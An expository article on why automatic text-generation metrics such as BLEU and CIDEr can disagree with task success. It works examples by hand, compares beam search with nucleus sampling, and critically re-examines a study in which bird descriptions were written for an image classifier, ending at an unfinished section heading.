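# Mismatch between intrinsic metrics and task performance in text generation

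## Text-generation metrics, decoding methods and task-based evaluation

Text generation is the automatic production of written language, as in machine translation, photo captioning and chatbots. People who build a text generation system, or generator, need to check many times a week whether their latest change made it better. Human judges are too expensive to use every time, so developers usually have people write a good text once, called the reference text, and use a program to measure how closely each new output resembles it.

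Most generated text is meant to be used, as when a walker follows route instructions, a doctor reads a summary, or a search engine takes a translated query. The person, model or program that has to use the text is its interpreter, and an evaluator can give the interpreter the text and record how often the interpreter succeeds. This success rate can disagree with a score for resemblance to a reference, because a text can copy nearly every word of the reference but get the one important word wrong, or share almost no wording with it and still work well.

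### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" evaluation go back to Karen Spärck Jones and Julia Galliers, computer scientists at the University of Cambridge. In *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) reviewed earlier tests of language software and concluded that they took too little account of the tasks and settings in which the software had to run. The report became a book, and a summary of a later talk by Spärck Jones, *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, quotes the book's definitions. An intrinsic criterion concerns what the system itself is built to produce, while an extrinsic criterion concerns the system's function, meaning its part in a larger arrangement of people and equipment, which the book calls a setup. For a translation program, the quality of the translated text is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease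 with which a human editor can repair the text is an extrinsic one.

Whether a measure is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on where the evaluator draws the system's boundary. If the system is a whole translation office, including its editors, then how fast it finishes translations is an intrinsic property, and the extrinsic question is whether the translations serve their readers, such as a scientist scanning foreign literature. *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (Spärck Jones, 1994) extends this point with an imaginary program that teaches house design to architecture students. How fast the students learn is intrinsic there because the setup is meant to teach.

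That paper also held that intrinsic tests of general-purpose language systems have limited value, and that such systems need extensive extrinsic testing in many environments. Walter, in *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, a 1998 review of the book, rejected the premise that a general system must be fitted to a task before anyone can evaluate it. Walter also complained that the book evaded the central problem, finding criteria for comparing systems, by leaving the criteria to be worked out case by case. This complaint still has some force, because a success rate on one task is hard to carry over to another, while a resemblance score appears to mean the same thing on every task.

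Current usage is simpler than the original. Belz, in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, a 2009 essay, puts it this way: intrinsic evaluations assess a system's properties in their own right, for example by comparing outputs with reference texts, and extrinsic evaluations assess the system's effect on something outside it, such as human performance at a task. Extrinsic evaluation also goes by the name task-based evaluation. When the evaluator hands a text to an interpreter and takes the interpreter's success as the text's score, the procedure is in-context evaluation. (It has nothing to do with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.)

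### BLEU, worked by hand

BLEU is the most familiar intrinsic metric. Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 for machine translation, and the U stands for "understudy", since the score was meant to stand in for human judges. It counts the word sequences that a candidate text shares with its references. A sequence of $n$ words is an n-gram, and BLEU uses lengths one to four. For each length the precision is

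$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in the candidate},\ \text{highest count of } g \text{ in any one reference}\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the candidate}}$$

where $g$ runs over the candidate's distinct n-grams. The minimum in the numerator is the clipping step. Without it, the candidate "the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against any reference that contains "the". BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

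$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ is the length of the reference. The penalty is needed because a very short text can have high precision. A candidate half as long as its reference keeps about 37% of its score.

Suppose the reference is "a small black bird with a short orange bill". Candidate A is "a small black bird with a short black bill". Candidate B is "its beak is orange and its body is small and black".

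| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8/9 | 3/11 |
| Two-word sequences | 6/8 | 0/10 |
| Three-word sequences | 5/7 | 0/9 |
| Four-word sequences | 4/6 | 0/8 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.75 | 0 |

A has "black" twice and the reference has it once, so clipping removes one match and leaves 8 of 9 words matched. The product of A's four precisions is 20/63, or about 0.317, and the fourth root of that is 0.75. B shares "orange", "small" and "black" with the reference but no two consecutive words, so three of its precisions are zero and the geometric mean is zero too. People often smooth the score for single sentences. Adding one to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the single-word one gives A 0.78 and B 0.13, so A still scores higher.

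If the interpreter is a birdwatcher who has to tell apart two species, one with an orange bill and one with a black bill, A leads to the wrong species and B to the right one. BLEU gives "orange", the one word in nine that decides the task, the same weight as "with". Researchers have run a similar experiment with real bird descriptions and an image classifier as the interpreter.

More references would help B a little, because someone would eventually write "beak is orange", but many datasets supply only one reference per example.

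### CIDEr and the metrics after it

Weighting words by how much they tell the reader is the obvious repair, and Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, built it into a metric for image captions. CIDEr first reduces each word to its stem, so that "fishing" and "fished" both become "fish". It then represents every sentence as a list of weights, one for each n-gram. The weight of n-gram $k$ in sentence $s$ is

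$$g_k(s) = \frac{\text{count of } k \text{ in } s}{\text{number of n-grams in } s} \times \log \frac{\text{number of images in the dataset}}{\text{number of images with } k \text{ in their references}}$$

CIDEr gives an n-gram a weight of zero if it appears in the references of every image, since the logarithm of one is zero, and a high weight if it appears in the references of few images. For each n-gram length from one to four, CIDEr takes the cosine similarity between the candidate's weights and each reference's weights (1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they share no n-grams) and averages over the references. The final score is the unweighted average over the four lengths.

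On the bird captions, CIDEr narrows the gap that BLEU opened but still ranks the misleading caption, A, first. The weights here are illustrative. The single words "a", "bird", "with", "its", "is" and "and" occur everywhere and weigh 0, "orange" and any phrase containing it weigh 3, and everything else weighs 1. On single words alone, A scores $5/\sqrt{13 \cdot 7} \approx 0.52$ and B scores $11/13 \approx 0.85$, so B is ahead, as the birdwatcher needs. But B shares no sequence of two or more words with the reference, so it scores zero on the other three lengths. Averaged over all four lengths, A scores about 0.42 and B about 0.21.

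CIDEr's mismatch with task performance is partly by design. Vedantam and colleagues wrote that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like," and they chose to measure human-likeness. CIDEr scores a caption by its similarity to the way most people would describe the image. To check the metric, they showed workers three sentences and asked which of two was more similar to the third, not which was better or more useful. They also found that five references per image, the norm at the time, did not capture a majority view, so they collected 50 each for 1,000 photographs and 500 clip-art scenes. Their instructions told caption writers that a good description should help others recognize the image among similar ones, but the score does not test for this.

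The evaluation server for MS COCO, a large captioning dataset, uses a variant called CIDEr-D. This variant multiplies the result by ten, so published CIDEr scores often exceed 1.

Later metrics measure more than shared wording. SPICE converts the caption and its references into sets of objects, attributes and relations ("bill", "bill is orange", "bird has bill") and measures their overlap. BERTScore pairs each word in the candidate with the most similar word in the reference, using a language model's internal vectors to measure similarity, so "beak" can partly match "bill". Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, and they predict a rating for a new translation from its source sentence and a reference. These metrics would probably score B more favorably. They are still intrinsic, because they don't test whether anyone can use the text for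 a task.

### Beam search and nucleus sampling

Some of the sharpest disagreements between metrics and task results appear when the same model is run with two different decoding methods. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The decoding method is the rule that uses these probabilities to generate text.

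A captioning model that has produced "a small black bird with a" might give these probabilities for the next word: "short" 0.50, "long" 0.25, "curved" 0.15, "hooked" 0.06, "striped" 0.04.

Beam search with a width of two keeps the two most probable partial texts, ending in "short" and "long", drops the other three, and extends the two it kept. If the model gives "black" 0.4 and "bill" 0.3 after "short", and "tail" 0.9 after "long", the products are 0.20 for "short black", 0.15 for "short bill" and 0.225 for "long tail". The search keeps "long tail" and "short black" and continues in the same way until the surviving texts are complete, then returns the most probable one. A greedy search, which is beam search with a width of one, would have kept only "short" at the first step and missed "long tail". Beam search is not random, so the same input always gives the same output.

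Nucleus sampling, proposed by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, draws the next word at random from the nucleus, the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$. With $p = 0.9$, the running total for the example is 0.50, 0.75, 0.90, so the nucleus is "short", "long" and "curved". The method sets the probabilities of "hooked" and "striped" to zero, divides the rest by 0.9 so that they sum to one again, and draws "short" with probability 0.556, "long" with 0.278 and "curved" with 0.167. The size of the nucleus changes from step to step. If the model gives one word a probability of 0.95, that word is the whole nucleus, but if hundreds of words are about equally plausible, the nucleus can hold hundreds. An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of words, which is too many in some contexts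 and too few in others.

### Why typical wording scores well

Overlap metrics favour beam search, as an example with the same five probabilities shows. Suppose that human caption writers choose the next word in exactly those proportions, and that there is one reference. A generator that always writes the most probable word matches the reference half the time. One that samples from the nucleus matches it with probability $0.556 \times 0.50 + 0.278 \times 0.25 + 0.167 \times 0.15 \approx 0.37$. Sampling from the full distribution reproduces human behaviour perfectly, but its probability of a match is only 0.34. If four words in a row behave like this independently, always choosing the most probable word is about three times as likely to match all four as nucleus sampling.

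More references shrink the advantage but do not reverse it. With five independent references, the chance that at least one has the generator's word is 97% for the most probable word and 84% for a word sampled from the nucleus.

A generator can score lower on BLEU or CIDEr merely because its wording varies as much as people's does. Whether this variation is useful depends on the task. It does not help when a sampled word is false, and sampling produces more false words. For some tasks, though, variety is the goal, as in experiments that train one model on text sampled from another.

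More probable text is not always better, even as measured by BLEU. In *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, Shaham and Levy (2021) ran beam search at many widths on an English-to-French translation model. BLEU (on the 0 to 100 scale) was 40.3 at width 1, peaked at 40.8 at widths 3 and 4, and fell to 38.7 at width 80 and 11.8 at width 320. These runs had no length correction, but the trend was similar with one. Wider beams find more probable texts, and Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) had found that the most probable text for translation models of that period was often empty. Narrow beams worked well partly because they missed these texts.

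The problem appears much earlier in longer, more open-ended text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters, the opening words of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They measured perplexity, which is how hard the text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, each word was as hard to predict as a random pick from 12 equally likely words. They also counted the passages that ended in a loop, with a phrase repeating at least three times.

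| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all words | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search produced text that was far more probable than what people write, and more than a quarter of it was stuck in a loop. In GPT-2, each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of another. Sampling from all words had the opposite problem. Thousands of individually unlikely words together have a fair amount of probability, so the model regularly picked an odd one and had to continue from it, and the text drifted into nonsense. Nucleus sampling produced text close to human writing in both probability and repetition.

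Holtzman and colleagues also had 20 annotators rate each of 200 texts per sampling method. They combined the ratings with the model's probabilities in a score called HUSE, which measures both quality and diversity. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and unrestricted sampling 0.67. HUSE came out near zero for any method that rules words out entirely, so they had to mix a tenth of the original distribution back in to make the comparison. The perplexity and loop counts do not depend on this adjustment.

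They conjecture that human text differs from high-probability text because people avoid stating the obvious. A text in which each word is as predictable as possible tells the reader very little. The exact percentages come from a 2019 model that was not trained to follow instructions, and they apply to open-ended continuation. The paper distinguishes this from translation and summarisation, where the input limits what the output can say and beam search does much less harm.

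### Ranking systems and ranking single texts

To find out whether a metric is any good, researchers compare its scores with some better measure and compute a correlation. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. A rank correlation uses only the order. Spearman's version, for $n$ items without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s rank on the metric and its rank on the better measure. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With five systems, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9. Kendall's version counts pairs instead: the number of pairs in the same order on both measures, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. The same swap gives 0.8. With so few systems a single exchange moves the result a lot, so small differences between such correlations mean little.

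A metric can be evaluated on whole systems, each with its average score over a test set, or on individual texts. It may do well at the system level and badly at the instance level, mostly because averaging removes noise. Suppose system X is truly better than system Y by 0.05 on the metric's scale, and each text's score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If one text from each system is compared, X scores higher about 57% of the time, which is barely better than chance. If scores are averaged over 1,000 texts from each, X almost always scores higher.

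A metric can also rank the texts from each system correctly but rank the systems themselves incorrectly. For example, if a generator always writes "beak" where the references have "bill", the metric may order that generator's texts correctly but lower all their scores by the same amount, placing the system below a worse one that writes "bill". Averaging over more texts does not remove this error, because it is the same in every text. Decoding methods differ from each other in this systematic way, so a large test set is less reassuring than it looks when comparing beam search with sampling.

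### How far BLEU predicts anything else

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collects the evidence on whether BLEU agrees with human evaluation. Using a method from medicine, Reiter fixed the search terms and inclusion rules in advance, then extracted the same information from every qualifying paper. Reiter found 284 correlations in 34 papers.

Doctors often cannot wait to see whether a drug prolongs life, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as the amount of virus in an AIDS patient's blood. BLEU can be seen as a similar surrogate for the usefulness of a text. A surrogate is useful only if earlier studies have shown that it predicts the real outcome. Belz gives the example of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers blood cholesterol but turned out to have no effect on overall mortality. Reiter took the correlation cut-offs from the German institute that assesses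 medical treatments, which essentially disregards surrogates with a correlation below 0.70 and counts 0.85 or more as high.

BLEU's correlations with human judgments were mostly medium or high only for machine translation at the system level. They were poor for single translated texts, and poor at both levels for other text generation, such as producing descriptions from data. Even for translation systems, the correlations varied widely. Every year WMT, an annual translation contest, compared BLEU with human rankings of German–English and English–German systems on news. For German to English the correlation was 0.12 in 2008, 0.90 in 2013 and 0.88 in 2016. For English to German it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. (The organisers changed from Spearman to Pearson correlation in 2014, which may account for some of that last drop.) If BLEU's validity varies so much within one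 contest on one pair of languages, it is hard to predict for a new setting. Reiter concluded that developers of translation systems can use BLEU to weed out bad ideas, but that nobody should rest a scientific claim mainly on it.

Only one of the 34 papers in the review, by Belz and Gatt in 2008, correlated system-level BLEU with how well people did a task, and all of those correlations were low or negative. The other papers compared BLEU with people's opinions of the text, and none of the 34 measured the effect on real users outside an experiment. One paper is weak evidence that BLEU fails to predict usefulness, but the review also found almost no evidence that BLEU does predict it.

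Human opinions may be a poor gold standard. Belz had already called the usual procedure a closed circle, because researchers blame the metric whenever it disagrees with human ratings, so no result could ever show that the ratings were wrong. In a 2005 study by Law and colleagues, which Belz cites, doctors rated graphs of medical data more highly than written descriptions of the same data, but made better diagnostic decisions with the descriptions. Belz proposed running task experiments once per metric, since running them on every system would cost too much, and then relying on the metric where it predicts task success. However, as WMT shows, a validation on one year's systems may not hold for the next year's.

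### What papers report now

BLEU remains widely used despite this criticism. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used several language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept 3,334 papers about open-ended text generation. Researchers checked samples of the papers by hand, and their results agreed reasonably well with the models' extractions. About 95% of the papers report automatic metrics. BLEU appears in 81.5% of the translation papers, and in 87.4% of those that deal with translation alone. COMET has been the second most common translation metric since 2022, used alongside BLEU. The most common summarisation metrics are BERTScore and ROUGE, an older word-overlap metric that emphasises recall, or how much of the reference the candidate covers.

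Authors seldom say what they think these scores measure. In a sample of 50 papers, Yang and colleagues found that authors named a quality, such as fluency or factual accuracy, for between a fifth and a third of the metrics. For BLEU, the figure was 12%, and the qualities named varied between papers.

The larger change is the use of language models to grade outputs, which fewer than 1% of the papers did before 2023 and 46% did in 2025. The share with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. However, papers that used a model as judge were somewhat more likely to include human evaluation too, which suggests that models were not simply replacing people. Of 679 papers with a model as judge, 254 compared its verdicts with human ones. Agreement was moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower, which is low by Reiter's cut-offs.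 The model judges also failed to match human judgments of how useful a text was for its task.

The survey sorts evaluations into automatic metrics, model judges and human evaluation, with no separate category for those that measure what an interpreter managed to do with the text. It also leaves out code generation and similar tasks, where running the output shows whether it works.

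## Bird descriptions written for an image classifier

Noble and Ilinykh (2023), in *Describe Me an Auklet*, trained one neural network to write descriptions of bird species and a second, the interpreter, to recognise those species in photographs. Before the test, the interpreter gets only the descriptions of the species and no photographs of them, so its accuracy shows how much the descriptions conveyed. Noble and Ilinykh call this accuracy communicative success and class it as a "semi-extrinsic" measure. The descriptions are used for a task, but only by another program in an experiment.

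They scored the same generators with BLEU and CIDEr and reported a mismatch between those metrics and task performance. Their results do show one, but mainly in comparisons between generators. The comparison they stress, beam search against nucleus sampling, is weak evidence for a mismatch.

### Photographs, captions and folds

The photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. In 2016 Scott Reed and colleagues collected ten English captions for every image. They gave the caption writers a labelled diagram of a bird's body and asked them not to describe the background or what the bird was doing. One caption of a Baltimore oriole mentions a black head, a yellow body and a light grey bill, which would fit many other photographs of the species. Because the captions were this general, Noble and Ilinykh could treat a caption of one photograph as a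 description of a species.

They ran the experiment five times, each time keeping 180 species as "seen" and setting aside a different 20 as "unseen", and averaged the results over the five folds. Each fold has 119 test photographs of unseen species, about six per species, so one photograph changes that fold's accuracy by a little under one percentage point.

The generator trains on photographs and species labels for all 200 species, but on captions for only the seen species. In the first fold, the fish crow was unseen, so the generator could learn what it looks like but had no captions describing it. The interpreter trains on photographs, labels and captions of the 180 seen species (84,820 training examples) and receives no information about the other 20 until it gets the generator's text.

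### How the generators represent a species

Both networks contain a classifier that stores a vector of 512 numbers for each species. A standard image-recognition network first reduces a photograph to 2,048 numbers. The classifier pairs these with each species vector, scores each pair, and converts the 200 scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the species vectors along with the rest of each network.

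The generator also has a decoder, which writes text one word at a time from a representation of the species. Noble and Ilinykh built three versions that differ only in this representation, two of them based on ideas from psychology. Prototype theory holds that people store a category as an abstract ideal, so the prototype generator gives the decoder the species vector from the classifier. Exemplar theory holds that people store a particularly representative member, so the exemplar generator gives the decoder the features of one photograph, the one the classifier is most certain belongs to the species. It reselects this photograph after every pass through the training data. The third version, here called the combined generator, joins the two representations end to end. Experimental evidence suggests that people use both strategies, so one might expect this version to do best.

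Each generator produced descriptions with beam search and with nucleus sampling, which makes six systems to compare.

### How the interpreter learns a species from text

The interpreter first passes a description through BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into a vector. Noble and Ilinykh had already fine-tuned BERT to guess the species from the captions of seen birds, because this made the interpreter much better in early trials. A small layer then converts BERT's 768 numbers into 512, the size of a species vector.

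In training, this layer has to put the vector of a caption, $\hat{v}$, close to the vector of the species that the caption describes. For each caption about species $\ell$, the procedure draws the vector $v_k$ of some species $k$. Half of the time this is the right species, and otherwise it is a random wrong one. The loss is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 1 - \cos(\hat{v}, v_k) & \text{if } k = \ell \\ \max\big(0,\ \cos(\hat{v}, v_k) - 0.1\big) & \text{if } k \neq \ell \end{cases}$$

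If the caption describes a marsh wren, a cosine of 0.6 with the marsh wren's vector adds 0.4 to the loss. A cosine of 0.4 with another small brown bird adds 0.3, and a cosine of 0.05 with a pelican adds nothing. Cosines of up to 0.1 with other species add nothing because some species do look alike, and the network shouldn't have to push their vectors all the way apart.

At test time, the interpreter converts one description of each unseen species into a vector, which it uses as that species' entry in its classifier. It then classifies photographs with all 200 species as possible answers. This is harder than choosing among only the 20 unseen species, because the interpreter learned the other 180 entries from photographs.

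Noble and Ilinykh report how often the classifier ranks the right species first (top-1 accuracy), how often it ranks it in the top five (top-5 accuracy), and the right species' mean rank among the 200. Lower ranks are better, and random guessing gives a mean rank of 100.5.

### The results

The figures in brackets are the spread across folds. BLEU-1 counts only single words, BLEU-4 is the usual BLEU score, and CIDEr is scaled by ten.

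| Generator and decoding | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Mean rank | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, beam search | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.80 (0.32) | 73 (17) | 2.7 | 13.6 (6.3) |
| Prototype, nucleus sampling | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.48 (0.08) | 75 (12) | 4.1 | 15.1 (5.0) |
| Exemplar, beam search | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.92 (0.08) | 46 (9) | 8.6 | 25.1 (3.9) |
| Exemplar, nucleus sampling | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1.42 (0.14) | 70 (7) | 6.8 | 18.3 (3.1) |
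| Combined, beam search | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.83 (0.30) | 94 (28) | 0.0 | 2.1 (1.1) |
| Combined, nucleus sampling | 0.69 | 0.32 | 1.40 (0.07) | 111 (14) | 0.8 | 4.1 (4.8) |
| Human caption | | | | 30 (6) | 19.1 | 44.1 (5.6) |
| Random guessing | | | | 100.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

BLEU and CIDEr cover the descriptions of all 200 species, while the interpreter's figures cover only the unseen species. So nine tenths of the text used to compute a BLEU score describes birds for which the generator had captions, and the interpreter never uses that text.

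The exemplar generator does best of the three on the task with either decoding method. This is slightly awkward for a study of whether models can describe a category in the abstract, because this generator works from a particular photograph. The training procedure may explain the result. The vectors of seen species are used in both classification and captioning, so captions help shape them, while the vectors of unseen species are used only in classification. At test time, the prototype generator's decoder may therefore receive a kind of vector it was not trained on, whereas an exemplar is always the features of some photograph.

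### Does beam search win on the metrics and lose on the task?

Beam search is ahead on BLEU-4 and CIDEr with all three generators, by 0.17 to 0.23 on BLEU-4 and 0.32 to 0.50 on CIDEr. On BLEU-1, nucleus sampling is ahead by 0.01 for two of the generators and by 0.09 for the prototype generator. Judging by BLEU-1, beam search does not choose better words, but it does put them in more typical sequences.

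With the exemplar generator, task performance is consistent with BLEU-4 and CIDEr. Beam search gets 25.1% against 18.3%, a gap about twice the spread across folds, and its mean rank is 24 places better.

The claim of a mismatch between decoding methods rests on the prototype generator, where nucleus sampling gets 15.1% and beam search 13.6%. Noble and Ilinykh conclude that the interpreter learned better from the more diverse text. But the 1.5-point gap amounts to about two photographs out of 119, and the spread across folds is 5.0 points for one method and 6.3 for the other. Mean rank is slightly better for beam search, at 73 against 75. The results suggest that the two methods did equally well here. This disagrees somewhat with BLEU-4, which is clearly higher for beam search, but it is far from reversing the BLEU-4 ranking.

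Under beam search, the prototype and combined generators score nearly the same on intrinsic metrics, with a BLEU-4 of 0.55 for both and CIDEr scores of 1.80 and 1.83. But the prototype generator reaches 13.6% top-5 accuracy on the task, while the combined generator reaches 2.1%, which is below the 2.5% expected from random guessing. Similarly, under nucleus sampling, the exemplar and combined generators have CIDEr scores of 1.42 and 1.40 but top-5 accuracies of 18.3% and 4.1%.

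The paper's appendix gives sample descriptions for ten unseen and ten seen species. For all 20, the combined generator with beam search wrote that the bird has black wings and a white belly, in the same words apart from one stray article. The birds include a hummingbird, a warbler with a yellow body and a Baltimore oriole. Identical descriptions become identical vectors, so the interpreter could not tell these species apart. Favouring the new species in general could hardly help, because they all had to compete with 180 entries learned from photographs.

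Such a sentence can score well on BLEU because it is a normal caption. Each species has several hundred human captions (ten for each of about 59 photographs), and if all of them serve as references, a stock phrase will easily match one. CIDEr gives common phrases less weight, but this only partly solves the problem.

For the ten unseen birds, beam search produced six different sentences from the exemplar generator, four from the prototype generator and one from the combined generator. Top-5 accuracy in the main results falls in the same order (25.1%, 13.6%, 2.1%), but CIDEr does not. Although ten birds is a small sample, counting distinct outputs is easy and would have quickly shown that the combined generator gave every bird the same description.

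The scores printed beside these samples do not fit the main results. Averaged over the ten unseen birds, the exemplar generator's top-5 accuracy is 0% with beam search and 38% with nucleus sampling, and the prototype generator's is 30% and 10%. Both rankings are the reverse of those in the table above. Ten species are only half of one fold, so chance could explain some of the mismatch, but not all of it. The main results give the combined generator with beam search a top-1 accuracy of 0.0 with no spread across folds. In the appendix, the same system identifies 66.7% of the Philadelphia vireo photographs, which alone would put the first fold's accuracy at 3.3%. Probably the appendix comes from a different training run, or one of the two sets of figures has an error, so the study is weak evidence about which decoding method is better. The collapse into a single sentence is visible in the text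 and doesn't depend on these scores.

Across the six systems, the Spearman correlation between metric score and top-5 accuracy, calculated from the published averages, is 0.20 for CIDEr, 0.26 for BLEU-4 and −0.31 for BLEU-1. All three are far below Reiter's minimum of 0.70, though six systems allow only a rough estimate.

### Selection by CIDEr

Noble and Ilinykh trained each generator for 20 passes through the data and kept the version whose beam search output, with a width of two, had the best CIDEr score on held-out photographs. They then used that same version for nucleus sampling, which tilts the comparison towards beam search on the metrics and quite possibly on the task. The three generators might also have ranked differently if the versions had been picked for task success. For the interpreter, they used a task measure and kept the version that gave unseen species the best mean rank.

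*Computational Models of Language and Vision* (Ilinykh, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the bird study, puts more emphasis on the agreement between metrics and task performance. According to the thesis, the interpreter performed best when texts were chosen by automatic metrics, and choosing more discriminative texts made it worse. This is correct at the top of the table, where CIDEr and BLEU-4 both pick the exemplar generator with beam search, the best of the six. The metrics are misleading further down, where a developer relying on CIDEr would have kept the combined generator as a close second.

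The thesis also studies paragraph-long image descriptions. For texts generated with deterministic methods such as beam search, BLEU correlated positively with human judgments of how well the information flows. If a metric's validity depends on the decoding method, it is especially unsuitable for comparing decoding methods.

### Discriminativity

Training a generator to predict the next word of a caption rewards safe descriptions that would suit many birds. To measure this tendency, Noble and Ilinykh defined the discriminativity of a phrase, where a phrase is a noun with its adjectives, such as "long curved bill":

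$$\text{disc}(x) = \exp\big(H(Y) - H(Y \mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures uncertainty about the species $Y$ before reading the phrase $x$, and $H(Y \mid x)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterward. The exponential of an entropy is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally likely species that would leave the same uncertainty. Discriminativity is therefore the factor by which a phrase reduces this number.

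If four species are equally common, a phrase that occurs with only one of them narrows the candidates from four to one, so its discriminativity is 4. The discriminativity is 2 for a phrase that occurs equally often with only two of the species, and 1 for a phrase that occurs equally often with all four. If 70% of the uses of "white crown" belong to one species and 10% to each of the other three, the remaining entropy is 0.94, its exponential is 2.56, and the discriminativity is 4/2.56, or about 1.56.

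With the 200 real species, the highest possible score is 200. Noble and Ilinykh give a score of 22.9 for a long curved bill, which narrows the candidates to the equivalent of about nine species, and 2.9 for a short pointy bill, which leaves the equivalent of about 69. They score a whole description by both the mean and the maximum of its phrases' scores.

Nucleus sampling produced far more discriminative text than beam search. Mean discriminativity was between 5.1 and 5.5 for its three generators, against 1.6 to 2.0 for beam search, and the maximum was 12 to 13, against 2.3 to 3.3. However, the best system on the task used beam search and had a mean of only 1.95, while the combined generator with nucleus sampling had a mean of 5.22 and a top-5 accuracy of 4.1%. Across the six systems, the rank correlation between discriminativity and top-5 accuracy was 0.31, hardly better than BLEU-4's. Discriminativity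 ranked the three beam search systems in the right order (1.95, 1.65, 1.58), but these differences were no larger than the spread across folds.

One reason for the failure is that the formula includes the phrase and the set of species but not the species being described. A crow described as having a long curved bill would earn the full 22.9. The measure rewards rare phrases whether or not they are true, and sampling produces more false ones. In the appendix, the nucleus-sampled text describes the sage thrasher as having a long neck of red feathers, while the human caption describes mostly white feathers with brown speckles. It describes the ruby-throated hummingbird's crown as orange, while the human caption says it is green. Noble and Ilinykh write that the generator's phrases "identify the correct class", but this measure can't establish that.

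A small change that would help is to score each phrase $x$ in a description of species $y$ by the ratio $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, the factor by which the phrase makes the right species more likely. In the example with four species, "white crown" would score 0.70/0.25 = 2.8 in a description of the species that usually has one, and 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 in a description of any of the others.

Species also differ in how much detail the classifier needs to identify them. The fish crow is black all over, and a nucleus-sampled description that mentions little more than a black bill, eye ring and crown was enough for the classifier to rank it first on every photograph. None of the six hummingbird descriptions ever put the bird in the top five. Ilinykh's thesis recommends comparing performance by species before deciding whether discriminative text helps, since a dataset average mixes easy birds with birds that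 closely resemble several others.

### An interpreter that knows one style of text

Noble and Ilinykh suggest that the generated descriptions may fall so far short of human ones because they lack the necessary visual information, or because they contain it in a form that the interpreter can't use. They find some evidence for the second explanation. The interpreter was trained only on human captions of birds, which have their own regular phrasing. Nucleus sampling often departs from that phrasing, as in a description that ends with "a long black bill head". An adjective and noun that would help a person may not help a network if its training data never used them in such a sentence.

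False phrases could also explain the same result, so high discriminativity with low accuracy is not conclusive. The appendix has a more direct clue. For five unseen species, the exemplar and prototype generators produced the same beam search sentence, except that the exemplar generator's version, as printed, has no full stop. The version without it did worse in all five cases. The sage thrasher's mean rank was 4.2 with the full stop and 192.5 without it, and the gray catbird's was 56.7 with it and 140.7 without it. The descriptions of the other 19 unseen species also differed between the two runs, but they can change a rank by at most 19 places. The appendix has other oddities, so this is only a clue, but it suggests that the interpreter responds to features of the text that no human reader would notice.

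A low score from such an interpreter could mean that a description is vague, false, or true and specific but oddly phrased. Each problem calls for a different change to the generator. To separate them, researchers could have people rewrite the nucleus-sampled descriptions in the style of the captions, keeping the content, and then run the test again. A rise in accuracy would indicate that the phrasing had lowered the score.

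One randomly chosen human caption per species gave a top-5 accuracy of 44.1%, against 25.1% for the best generator. Part of this lead may come from the interpreter's familiarity with the style of the human captions, since it trained on captions from the same collection. Text could still score higher than 44.1%, because the caption writers described one photograph and did not try to distinguish the species from its relatives. In the appendix, human captions for two of the ten unseen species give the correct species mean ranks of about 108 and 111, which is worse than guessing.

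Noble and Ilinykh were puzzled that the interpreter classified more photographs of seen species correctly when the new species' descriptions came from the best generator (43.7%) than when they came from people (36.4%). They suggest that generated texts can be more useful than human ones, either because the interpreter relies on spurious regularities or because people leave out what other people already know. A simpler explanation is that the generated descriptions were worse. As the paper's own appendix points out, the interpreter uses text at this stage only for the 20 new species. When their descriptions are good, it wrongly assigns some photographs of seen species to them. When the descriptions are poor, it rarely chooses the new species at all, so it makes fewer of these errors. Anyone who uses such a test should therefore look at both groups of species together.

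Noble and Ilinykh propose using generated texts "in context" to see how much important information they carry. The collapse of the combined generator is a good argument for this, because it showed clearly in the interpreter's results but not in BLEU or CIDEr scores. However, this makes every result depend on the interpreter as well as on the text.

### Later interpreters for the same task

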